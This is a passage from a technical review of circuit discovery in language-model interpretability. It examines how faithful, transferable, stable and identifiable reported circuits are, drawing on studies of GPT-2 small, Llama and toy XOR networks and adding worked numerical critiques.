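Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by searching for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit had to fit several prompts at once. On one template for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, while some larger circuits reached about 80. Across prompts, unfaithfulness was usually highest where the model's response was weakest. Absolute error tended to be smaller where the response was weaker, so the prompts with extreme scores did not have unusually large errors. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern, with some exceptions,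 in IOI and the greater-than task, and in Pythia-160M.

They attribute the pattern to what they call selective contribution scaling. When the model responds strongly, a few important edges contribute much more than usual while the minor ones hardly change. When it responds weakly, the minor edges make up a larger share of the total, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out more of it.

This can't be the whole explanation for a score of 20. If all edges pushed the output in the same direction, omitting some could remove at most the entire response, and unfaithfulness could not exceed 1. A higher value requires contributions that oppose each other and nearly cancel in the full model but not in the circuit. A weak response can therefore result from strong opposing contributions, which a full account of the mechanism would need to include.

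Wu and colleagues tested circuits found by their own search algorithm, not the 26 heads that Miller and colleagues tested, but Miller and colleagues' objection still applies to the outliers. The full model's average logit difference on IOI is 3.56. On a prompt with that value, a score of 10,000% would require the circuit to have a logit difference of 356, which is far outside any plausible range. The outliers must therefore be prompts on which the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits.

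The objection doesn't explain away the 50-point range, which covers only the middle half of the scores and so excludes the outliers. GPT-2 small also gives the right name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3% of prompts, usually by a clear margin. At the average logit difference, 50 percentage points correspond to about 1.8 logits.

Some failures also appear in measures that don't involve division. Wu and colleagues tested the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on another prompt for the same task, "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, and the circuit for that prompt gave it a probability 0.07 higher. The senators circuit gave the wrong form a probability 0.22 higher than the right one.

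Wu and colleagues recommend averaging before dividing, which removes the outliers but lets errors in opposite directions cancel again. Reporting each prompt's error in logits, next to the full model's logit difference, avoids both problems.

### Searching for the worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked directly for the prompts on which the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits do worst. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they replaced the values on all edges outside the circuit with values from the corrupted prompt, then measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

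| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum | Same top answer as the model in the ten worst pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1 of 10 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 10 of 10 |

The greater-than circuit was the most reliable. Its worst pairs combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a year ending in 01, which allows almost any answer. Shi and colleagues had removed about half of this circuit's edges without loss, so a circuit can contain many unnecessary edges and still match the model's behavior well.

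The IOI circuit failed on ordinary sentences. Its worst failure was on "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", by more than 5 logits, but the circuit's was "them".

The circuit's output was "them" in eight of the ten worst pairs, probably because of the replacement values. In the Tiffany example, these values came from a prompt in which Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink to someone. Because that prompt names three different people, "them" is a natural continuation. Components outside the circuit evidently carry this information and can override the circuit. The usual logit difference would miss such a failure because it compares only the two names.

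These pairs are a harsh test, since the replacement prompt could also mention a different place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice on the grounds that places and objects play no role in the explanation of the IOI circuit. They also repeated the test with the place and object matched, as in the original dataset. The average divergence fell, but the worst IOI pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In the worst matched pairs, the circuit predicted the giver's name or a name from the replacement prompt with high confidence, so it also failed to choose the right name.

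Seven of the ten worst docstring failures used the same replacement prompt, a corrupted function definition with a parameter called `file`. In all seven, the circuit answered `file`, which did not appear in the clean prompt. This shows that components outside the circuit can promote a parameter name. It is unclear how much they contribute on ordinary prompts, because the wrong answer in these cases came from the replacement prompt.

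The cause of the IOI failures is less clear. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso note that the worst pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. They report that the pattern was even clearer in earlier runs with a fixed corrupted prompt.

The ten listed pairs are weak evidence for this. They contain only six different clean prompts, of which three involve a basketball, two a necklace and one a kiss. The dataset's third romantic object, a ring, never appears. All ten pairs also fit another pattern, in which the right answer is a name usually given to women, while the giver and everyone in the replacement prompt have names usually given to men. Varying the objects and the names separately would show which matters.

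The divergences also need checking. In one of the ten pairs, the model strongly favoured "Allison" and the circuit also ranked it first, yet the paper gives a divergence of 13.5. A divergence that large would normally mean the circuit gave the name a probability of about 1 in 700,000, but the top-ranked token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000. The listed answers are therefore more reliable evidence than the size of the divergences.

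uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate how many prompts such a search needs. With 59 independent prompts, the probability that the largest divergence observed reaches the true 95th percentile is

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 95\%.$$

Finding rarer failures takes larger samples. If a failure affects one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 59 has about a 6% chance of including such a prompt, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000. The million pairs provide much less information than a million independent samples would, because they reuse the same 1,000 clean prompts. The search also couldn't find failures involving anything outside the dataset's fixed lists, which contain only eight objects.

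### Changing the wording

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits still work when the prompts change. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks for GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding, in which the prompt lists the contents of several boxes and the model has to name what is in one of them. The variants changed the sentence structure, the number of items or the kind of words, such as "Person X" instead of a first name.

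For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges. They then tested the circuit on 200 prompts from another variant and compared its score with that of the other variant's own circuit. A transfer failed if the circuit's score fell short by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts. The table shows how many pairs of variants had successful transfer in both directions, in one or in neither.

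| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe one task in two models. The results for single pairs are more informative. For example, IOI circuits failed to transfer between name prompts and letter prompts in either direction in all three models. GPT-2 small got 99.8% of the letter prompts right, but the circuit found on names recovered 56% of the model's behaviour on those prompts, compared with 83% for the circuit found on letters.

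The order of the names also mattered, as it had for Miller and colleagues. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts with the repeated name first scored 0.55 on prompts with the other order, almost as high as the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on those prompts. The second circuit scored 0.52 on prompts with the repeated name first, compared with 0.85 for the first circuit. The model answered at least 98.8% of the prompts correctly in both orders.

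The failures vary widely in size, since the criterion counts a drop from 98% to 92% in Qwen as well as one from 93% to 39%. The noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which can also change the circuit found. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58. Between variants, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. Most of the difference in edges between variants therefore also appears when the search is repeated on different prompts from one variant, so the scores are better evidence than the overlaps.

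Wu and colleagues found a sharper division when they computed a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. In the greater-than task, the circuits changed gradually with the starting year instead of forming separate groups. Franco and colleagues (2026) also found several circuits for IOI and proposed describing circuits for particular kinds of prompt instead of whole tasks.

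Circuits also differed between templates in models trained to have few nonzero weights. Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's sparse Python models on closing strings with the right quotation mark. The circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in its closest dense counterpart. Among the sparse models, the overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose too.

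Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can test every template. This goes further than their evidence, since an unlimited number of templates could still rely on a few circuits, as the two groups in the agreement task suggest. Their results do show that researchers can't assume a circuit works on untested templates.

Adding more templates to the search can raise the average score without finding one mechanism that handles them all. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for IOI scored 0.24 on sequence completion, and the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI. A search on an equal mixture returned a circuit of the same size that scored 0.63 on both. Of its edges, 27% belonged to both original circuits, 39% only to the IOI circuit and 32% only to the sequence completion circuit.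 The effect did not appear in two of the nine task pairs tested with a cruder search algorithm.

One proposed method groups the prompts before the search by which edges matter for each prompt, then finds a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction, the groups largely matched the variants, although the method had no information about which variant each prompt came from. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently better separated than those from random groups. The method can therefore help researchers see where to narrow a claim, but they still need to test the narrower claim.

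### When the circuit and the model disagree

A circuit's score can fall for several reasons, so researchers need to compare the circuit's answer with both the model's answer and the correct one.

| Model | Circuit | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | No failure of the circuit if it makes the same error |
| Right | Wrong | The circuit lacks something the model uses, or the ablation interferes |
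| Wrong | Right | The circuit omits something that misleads the model |
| Right | Right | Supports the claim only if both use the same route |

GPT-2 small got none of the addition prompts right, so Rai and colleagues did not look for an addition circuit in it. Partial failure is harder to interpret. On IOI prompts with three people instead of two, the model's accuracy was only 61%. The two-person circuit scored 0.42 on these prompts, and the three-person circuit scored 0.56. The two-person circuit's lower score could reflect the difficulty of the prompts as much as a different mechanism. Rai and colleagues also excluded one pair of entity-binding variants in Qwen because the score's denominator was nearly zero, and one circuit's score on that pair reached 2.49.

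On the letter prompts, the circuit clearly fails at a task the model can undoubtedly do. A different circuit of the same size does much better under the same ablation.

When a circuit succeeds on a prompt where the model fails, it does better at the task but is a worse explanation of the model. This can happen if the circuit leaves out heads that suppress the right name. Average scores above 100% suggest that this could happen in IOI, but they don't prove it, because a circuit can exceed the model's logit difference on prompts that both get right.

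A circuit and the model can also agree on the right answer when the proposed algorithm can't explain it. One of Rai and colleagues' IOI variants adds a sentence about Mary talking on the phone between the opening and "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so discarding the repeated name no longer gives an answer. GPT-2 small still got 68% of these prompts right. The circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts scored 0.61, and the circuit found on the longer prompts scored 0.56. When Rai and colleagues searched for circuits by ablating edges directly, the two scores were 0.95 and 0.92.

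The same edges therefore support the right answer in a case that the stated rule doesn't cover. Perhaps the heads respond mainly to the most recent repetition, which is still "John". If so, the circuit may contain the right components while the description of what they do is too simple. Output scores alone can't settle this. A researcher would have to compare where the name movers attend on the two kinds of prompt, and check whether they attend to the same words when the rest of the model is ablated.

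### What a record of failures should contain

When a paper lists the inputs on which a circuit fails, other researchers can check the proposed causes. They can do this with the list of the ten worst IOI pairs, but could not with only the maximum divergence of 14.64.

Failures can also show how to narrow a claim. The greater-than circuit's worst cases give no reason to do so, but the results on letter prompts suggest that an IOI circuit found on first names should be claimed only for first names. If researchers publish only the average, the next person to use the circuit has to rediscover such limits.

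A useful record would contain the following fields, filled in here for the worst IOI pair.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" |
| Model's output | "Tiffany" (logit 19.60), then "the" (14.24) |
| Circuit's output | "them" (17.16), then "the" (16.74) |
| Ablation | All edges outside the circuit replaced with values from the prompt about Samuel, Adam and Daniel |
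| Frequency | Worst of a million sampled pairs |
| Suspected cause | The replacement prompt calls for "them"; the names' gender may also matter (both untested) |
| Claim narrowed afterwards | No; the paper calls for more robust circuits |

The ablation field should identify the exact replacement prompt, because the same input can pass with one replacement and fail with another. Ideally, the frequency field should also give the share of all prompts on which the circuit's top answer differs from the model's, since the worst case alone doesn't show whether failures are common. Researchers should state how many prompts they searched and how they chose them, because finding no failures in 59 prompts from one template is much weaker evidence than finding none in 3,000 prompts from many templates.

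## Would another sample or another analyst find the same circuit?

A published circuit usually comes from one set of prompts and one set of analysis settings. Another researcher might find different edges by sampling new prompts for the same task, or by keeping the prompts and changing the settings. Using more prompts can reduce the differences due to sampling, but not those due to settings.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

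Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a problem of estimating averages. Let $S_e(x, x')$ be the change in the output measure when we patch edge $e$ from the corrupted prompt $x'$ into the clean prompt $x$. A claim about a task concerns the average effect over all prompts for that task. Researchers can only estimate it from the $n$ prompts they have:

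$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_e(x_i, x'_i), \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts. The search then keeps the edges with the largest estimates, so the circuit depends on the sample as well as the model.

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts for IOI and the greater-than task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, so an edge with an average effect of 0.2 would commonly vary between 0.1 and 0.3. For the gradient-based estimates from edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

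Méloux and colleagues conclude that this noise makes it hard to identify stable circuits from a finite sample. Variation across single prompts isn't enough to show this, because averaging removes much of it. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and one equal to the mean gives 10%. Strong edges should be easy to find at that precision. Instability is more likely near the cutoff, where many edges may have almost equal averages and small errors determine which ones are included.

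### How to read an overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard overlap, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose two circuits have 200 edges each and share 15. Together they contain $200 + 200 - 15 = 385$ different edges, so the overlap is $15/385 \approx 3.9\%$.

That overlap is about 13 times what we would expect by chance, but 185 of the 200 edges in each circuit are missing from the other. The chance estimate uses a common graph of GPT-2 small with 32,491 edges. This graph has more edges than the 11,611-edge version because it treats the three inputs of each attention head (queries, keys and values) separately. Two random sets of 200 edges from it would share $200^2/32{,}491 \approx 1.2$ edges on average, an overlap of about 0.3%.

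Overlap falls faster than the share of common edges. Two 200-edge circuits with half their edges in common overlap by 33%, and an overlap of 80% requires 178 shared edges. Differences in size also lower overlap. If a 1,000-edge circuit contains all of a 200-edge one, the overlap is 20%.

The measure also counts every edge equally, so it can hide a stable core. Suppose a search for 200-edge circuits always picks the same 100 strong edges and draws the other 100 at random from 300 edges with nearly equal scores. Two such circuits share about 133 edges, so their measured overlap is only about 50%, although both contain all 100 strong ones. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure weighted by importance might reveal such a core.

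### Changing the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of sampling with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing prompts at random from the original set and allowing repeats. They made 100 such sets and ran the whole search on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The table shows results averaged over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

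| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

If two circuits had 200 edges each, an overlap of 0.561 would mean they shared about 144 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and all three averages are below that. The Llama circuits varied more than those in GPT-2 small, so the method may become less stable in larger models.

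The comparison between the rows is less reliable, though the researchers infer from it that circuits withstand changes of wording better than sampling noise. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, so sampling noise alone can't explain why new prompts gave a much higher overlap. The rows also cover different tasks. The researchers didn't paraphrase prompts for subject-verb agreement. On that task, circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model disagreed with the full model on about three-quarters of prompts, so leaving it out probably lowers the average error in the last row.

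For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed several clusters. This could mean that the search alternated between a few distinct circuits, but Méloux and colleagues point out that a handful of borderline edges could produce the same pattern. They also distinguish instability, which might disappear with more prompts or better estimates, from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data can't single out one circuit.

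### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of edge attribution patching on the same prompts. The table shows six of them for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The reference circuit is the median of the seven, and the number of shared edges is calculated from the sizes and overlaps they report.

| Method | Edges | Shared with reference | Overlap | Circuit error |
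|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: gradients averaged between inputs, mean replacement | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Same, corrupted-prompt replacement | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| Gradients at the two end points only | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 0.20 |
| Gradient at one point | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.20 |
| Gradients averaged between activations | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| Corrupted-prompt replacement, median of scores instead of sum | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 |

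The six circuits have almost the same error, so a researcher couldn't use it to choose between them. The overlap of 0.571 comes entirely from a difference in size, because the reference circuit contains all 16 edges of the smaller one. The two lowest overlaps reflect real differences in which edges were identified as important.

The IOI results for the same model are weaker evidence of instability. The overlap with the reference fell as low as 0.071, but the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Differences between circuits that fail to reproduce the model's behaviour don't necessarily cast doubt on circuits that reproduce it. The errors were similarly high on subject-verb agreement, but the overlaps with the reference were all above 0.5.

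### 15,840 ways to analyse one task

Mahale varied seven of the many choices a researcher makes when looking for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small: the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation measure, the size threshold, the prompt variant, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale preregistered the analysis plan and the criteria for each result before running the main experiment.

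The study examines whether a circuit could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the dominant part of the network and a size class, such as "late layers, sparse". These statements have little value as evidence if two competent analysts would file different ones about the same system.

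Of the 15,840 combinations of settings that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a statement. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The table shows how often two statements differed.

| Pairs compared | Share with different statements |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Pairs with the same evaluation measure | 59.4% |
| All pairs, statement without the size class | 57.3% |
| Pairs of equal size, statement without the size class | 27.1% |
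| Random circuits of equal size, statement without the size class | 38.2% |

Circuit size explains a large part of the disagreement. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can't overlap with a 500-edge one by more than 2%. From the number of circuits at each size, we calculate that about 47% of the pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, whichever edges the searches selected. The 4% median is therefore poor evidence that analysts who settle on circuits of the same size would choose different edges. It does show that analysts might disagree about how many edges the circuit has.

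The two most common statements are that the behaviour is in early layers and distributed (41.1% of circuits), and that it is in late layers and sparse (28.5%). Mahale considers these contradictory, but they can both be true, because a large circuit can contain a small one concentrated in late layers. The circuits with 10,000 edges all led to the early-layer statement, and they make up about two-thirds of that group.

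The 27.1% figure is better evidence of disagreement because differences in size can't contribute to it. But it understates how much small circuits vary, since it includes pairs of very large circuits, which never disagreed. Among equal-size pairs with at most 2,000 edges, the full statements differed about 45% of the time.

Discovered circuits led to more consistent statements than random circuits of the same size, both on average and at sizes up to 200 edges, so the searches do find something about the model. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits were more consistent, but only because random sets that large involve nearly every head and MLP layer and so almost always lead to the same statement.

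The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale had preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m but not yet run it. In 52.3% of the analyses, no circuit met the size rule. That share ranged from 0.3% when the evaluation measure was comprehensiveness to 77.9% when it was sufficiency, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the circuits found instead of the planned 25%. The grid gives every combination of options equal weight, but analysts often copy each other's defaults, so their results would probably disagree less often than results from two random combinations.

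### Ways to make discovery more stable

One remedy is a less noisy score. The usual averaged-gradient method takes gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, then multiplies their average by the total change in the edge's activation. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), which multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that step. If $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$ and $a_k$ the activation, the two scores are

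$$\text{averaged gradient} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

Suppose one edge's activation rises by 3 while the gradient is 2, then by 1 while the gradient is 0. This changes the output by 6, which is also the edge's CEAP score. Its averaged-gradient score is the total rise times the average gradient, or $4 \times 1 = 4$. If a second edge's activation rises steadily by 5 with a gradient of 1, both methods score it 5. The averaged-gradient method then ranks the second edge higher, although the first has the larger effect.

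Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly in this sense if the output is a sum of separate contributions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the circuit stays the same on new prompts, so they tested this. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit for each set, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They did this in four GPT-2 and Pythia models on three tasks, keeping the prompt templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than the averaged-gradient method's or about equally, and were about as faithful. Each comparison used only four samples, but the result held broadly across models and tasks.

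Another remedy is to repeat the search on many subsets of the prompts and keep what they agree on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each prompt with probability $p$, run any search algorithm on the rest, and do this 1,000 times. They keep a component if its selection rate is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, exclude it if its rejection rate is reliably above $\tau$, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, the result is meant to survive any $r$ additions, removals or replacements of prompts, where

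$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

For IOI, they used $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$, which gives $r = 9$ for a set of 100 prompts. Suppose someone replaces nine prompts. A run has a $0.95^9 \approx 63\%$ chance of deleting all nine positions, in which case its result is the same as before. The replacements can affect only the other 37% of runs, so a selection rate above 90% stays above 53%. With ten replacements, it could fall below half.

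The proof therefore guarantees that most runs still select the component after the changes, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the certified circuit stays the same. A selection rate of 53% is below the 90% threshold, so the procedure could abstain on a component it had kept if it were repeated on the changed prompts.

The largest guarantees also depend on extreme deletion rates. For the greater-than task, Anani and colleagues deleted each prompt with probability $p = 0.99$ and reported $r = 50$. With 100 prompts, each run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none ($0.99^{100}$). A component can therefore reach a selection rate above 90% only if the search also selects it in runs with no prompts, or if the procedure avoids empty sets in a way the simple proof doesn't cover.

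In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits and those from the standard method answered all the original-style test prompts correctly, but the certified circuits had 58% fewer edges for IOI and 75% fewer for greater-than. The comparison favours certification somewhat, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$ and reported the best for each task. The certified IOI circuit still contained 12.9% of the model's edges, or about 4,200.

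Neither remedy addresses disagreement about settings, but *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does so for attribution graphs. The method prunes one graph under several thresholds and keeps only the edges that survive every time, so switching between these thresholds can't remove an edge it keeps. This guarantee doesn't extend to other thresholds, and the method doesn't vary the prompt or the way of estimating effects.

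In the main example, three pruning thresholds gave graphs of 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. Each smaller graph is contained in the next, so the consensus is the 625-edge graph, and a researcher using only the strictest threshold would have found the same circuit. The consensus retained 78% of the influence on the output, compared with 73% for the 625 most influential edges in the largest graph. With 25 thresholds, the consensus shrank to 180 edges and retained 72% of the influence.

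Parekh also tested whether the consensus features are causally important in the model itself. For 20 prompts, he set a random half of the internal states to zero, then restored the ones that corresponded to consensus features. This raised the correct token's logit more than restoring other, matched states on 17 of the 20 prompts (p = 0.0026). When he instead corrupted the states with values from another prompt, restoring the consensus states did better on only 13 of 20 (p = 0.26). The evidence that the consensus is causally important therefore depends on the type of corruption.

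### Stable but wrong

A search that ignored the prompts and always returned the same 200 edges would have 100% overlap in every resampling test and would pass certification for the same reason.

Real search methods can make consistent errors too. Edge attribution patching can miss both edges that feed an OR gate. More prompts would make its near-zero estimates more precise but still wrong. A vote across subsets would then certify that both edges lie outside the circuit, and a consensus across pruning thresholds would never include them.

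A circuit can also be stable because all the prompts share a quirk. If they all come from one template, resampling them can't show how the circuit behaves on other templates. The guarantee of nine changes for IOI covers replacing nine of the 100 prompts with ones from a new template, but not replacing all 100. Parekh describes stability as agreement across configurations, not causal correctness.

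### Why some studies find high stability

Other researchers report much more stable results than the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found with bootstrap samples. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits that can steer a model away from behaviours such as toxic language. Redrawing the example prompts with different random seeds did not change the steering vectors or the reduction in the behaviour. Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits also converge across seeds. In Mahale's study, comparing only analyses with the same seed lowered the disagreement by just 0.09 percentage points.

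These results measure different things.

| Study | What differed between runs | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | The sample of prompts | Edges |
| Wu and colleagues | The sample of prompts, within one template | Edges |
| Saadatinia and colleagues | The sample of prompts | Steering vectors and their effect |
| Anani and colleagues | The random seed of the certification procedure | Certified circuits |
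| Mahale | All settings, with the seed either fixed or free | Short statements |

Changing the seed alone could still change a circuit, despite Mahale's result. Two analyses with the same seed usually differ in several other settings, and those differences are enough to produce nearly all the disagreement. The statements are also coarse, so many edges can change without altering them.

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia and colleagues compute a steering vector for each layer by averaging the directions of all the features in the circuit. These averages change less than the circuit does. Suppose two runs each find 20 features and have 18 in common. They share 18 of the 22 distinct features ($18/22 \approx 82\%$), but if the directions are perpendicular and of equal length, the cosine similarity of the two averages is 0.9. Any similarity between the unshared features would raise it further.

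Their selection rule is also less sensitive to sampling noise. It keeps 30 edges between features that are active on the same prompts and have similar directions. The directions come from a trained sparse autoencoder, so their similarity is the same for every sample. The rule doesn't measure the effect of intervening on each edge, and the researchers call the selected edges candidate indicators of causal influence. High stability under this rule therefore doesn't imply that searches based on causal effects would be equally stable.

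Circuit size could also explain part of the gap. The certified IOI circuit for reworded prompts contains 48.7% of GPT-2 small's edges. Two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 32%, compared with 0.3% for circuits of 200 edges, so the same overlap is weaker evidence of agreement when the circuits are larger.

Results agree better when the designs are more alike. Rai and colleagues found an overlap of 0.58 between circuits from separate halves of the same prompts, which is close to the bootstrap average of 0.561. To find out which differences in design matter, researchers would need to run the competing methods on the same model and samples, with equal numbers of edges, and compare both the edges and the circuits' outputs.

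## If several circuits fit, are there several mechanisms?

More prompts and fixed settings can make a search return the same circuit every time, but a quite different circuit might still pass the same tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters uniquely. The equation $y = (a + b)x$ isn't identifiable, because data can determine the sum $a + b$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted criteria.

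### Every explanation of a tiny network

To test this, they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- Circuit first: list every subnetwork, run each on its own, and keep those that always give the right answer. Then look for ways to label each neuron's activations as 0 or 1 so that every neuron acts as a logic gate.
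- Algorithm first: write down a formula for XOR, then look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when values are swapped between inputs.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

Méloux and colleagues then varied the networks and their training.

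| Change | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| More logic gates trained in parallel | Fewer, up to four gates | Fewer, up to four gates |
| Training continued to a very low loss | No clear change | Slightly fewer algorithms fit |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Mean rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |

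Noise nearly halved the number of circuits, but each remaining circuit had many more interpretations. In the size experiment, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. The circuit-first counts in that experiment are lower bounds, because the search skipped the densest circuits.

These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas in their list and found four that fitted, in 12 places. Two of the four are

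$$\neg(A \land B) \land (A \lor B) \quad\text{and}\quad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big).$$

These two formulas are rewrites of each other by De Morgan's law, and they fit the same pairs of neurons with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas are also rewrites of each other, so the 12 places reduce to six. All four formulas compute "A or B, but not both", and none uses the alternative, "A without B, or B without A".

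Many of the circuit-first interpretations arise in a similar way. In one circuit of this network, a first-layer neuron's activation is high when both inputs are 0, intermediate when one input is 1, and low when both are 1. If the boundary between 0 and 1 is placed below the intermediate level, the neuron is a "not both" gate. If it is placed above that level, the neuron is a "neither" gate. Labeling the neuron as a Boolean gate requires choosing a boundary, which a description with three levels wouldn't need.

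The tests are also easy to pass, since XOR has only four input combinations. A function that assigned true or false to each at random would match XOR one time in 16. A language model's behaviour on thousands of prompts is harder to match by luck, but the model also has far more subnetworks that might match it.

Some evidence suggests that the problem persists in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained an image classifier to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each could be joined to any valid circuit in the earlier layers, which were too large to search, to form a complete circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of reported neuron groups in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less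 common when it was high.

### Different subgraphs, algorithms and levels

Two made-up networks illustrate a real difference in mechanism. Network P has the neurons $s = A + B$ and $h = \text{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$ and outputs $s - 2h$. Network Q has the neurons $u = \text{ReLU}(A - B)$ and $v = \text{ReLU}(B - A)$ and outputs $u + v$.

| A, B | $s$ | $h$ | Output of P | $u$ | $v$ | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
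| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q produce the same outputs with different algorithms. P checks whether either input is 1 and cancels the answer if both are, whereas Q checks for A without B and for B without A. We can tell them apart by their internal values, because no neuron in Q responds when both inputs are 1.

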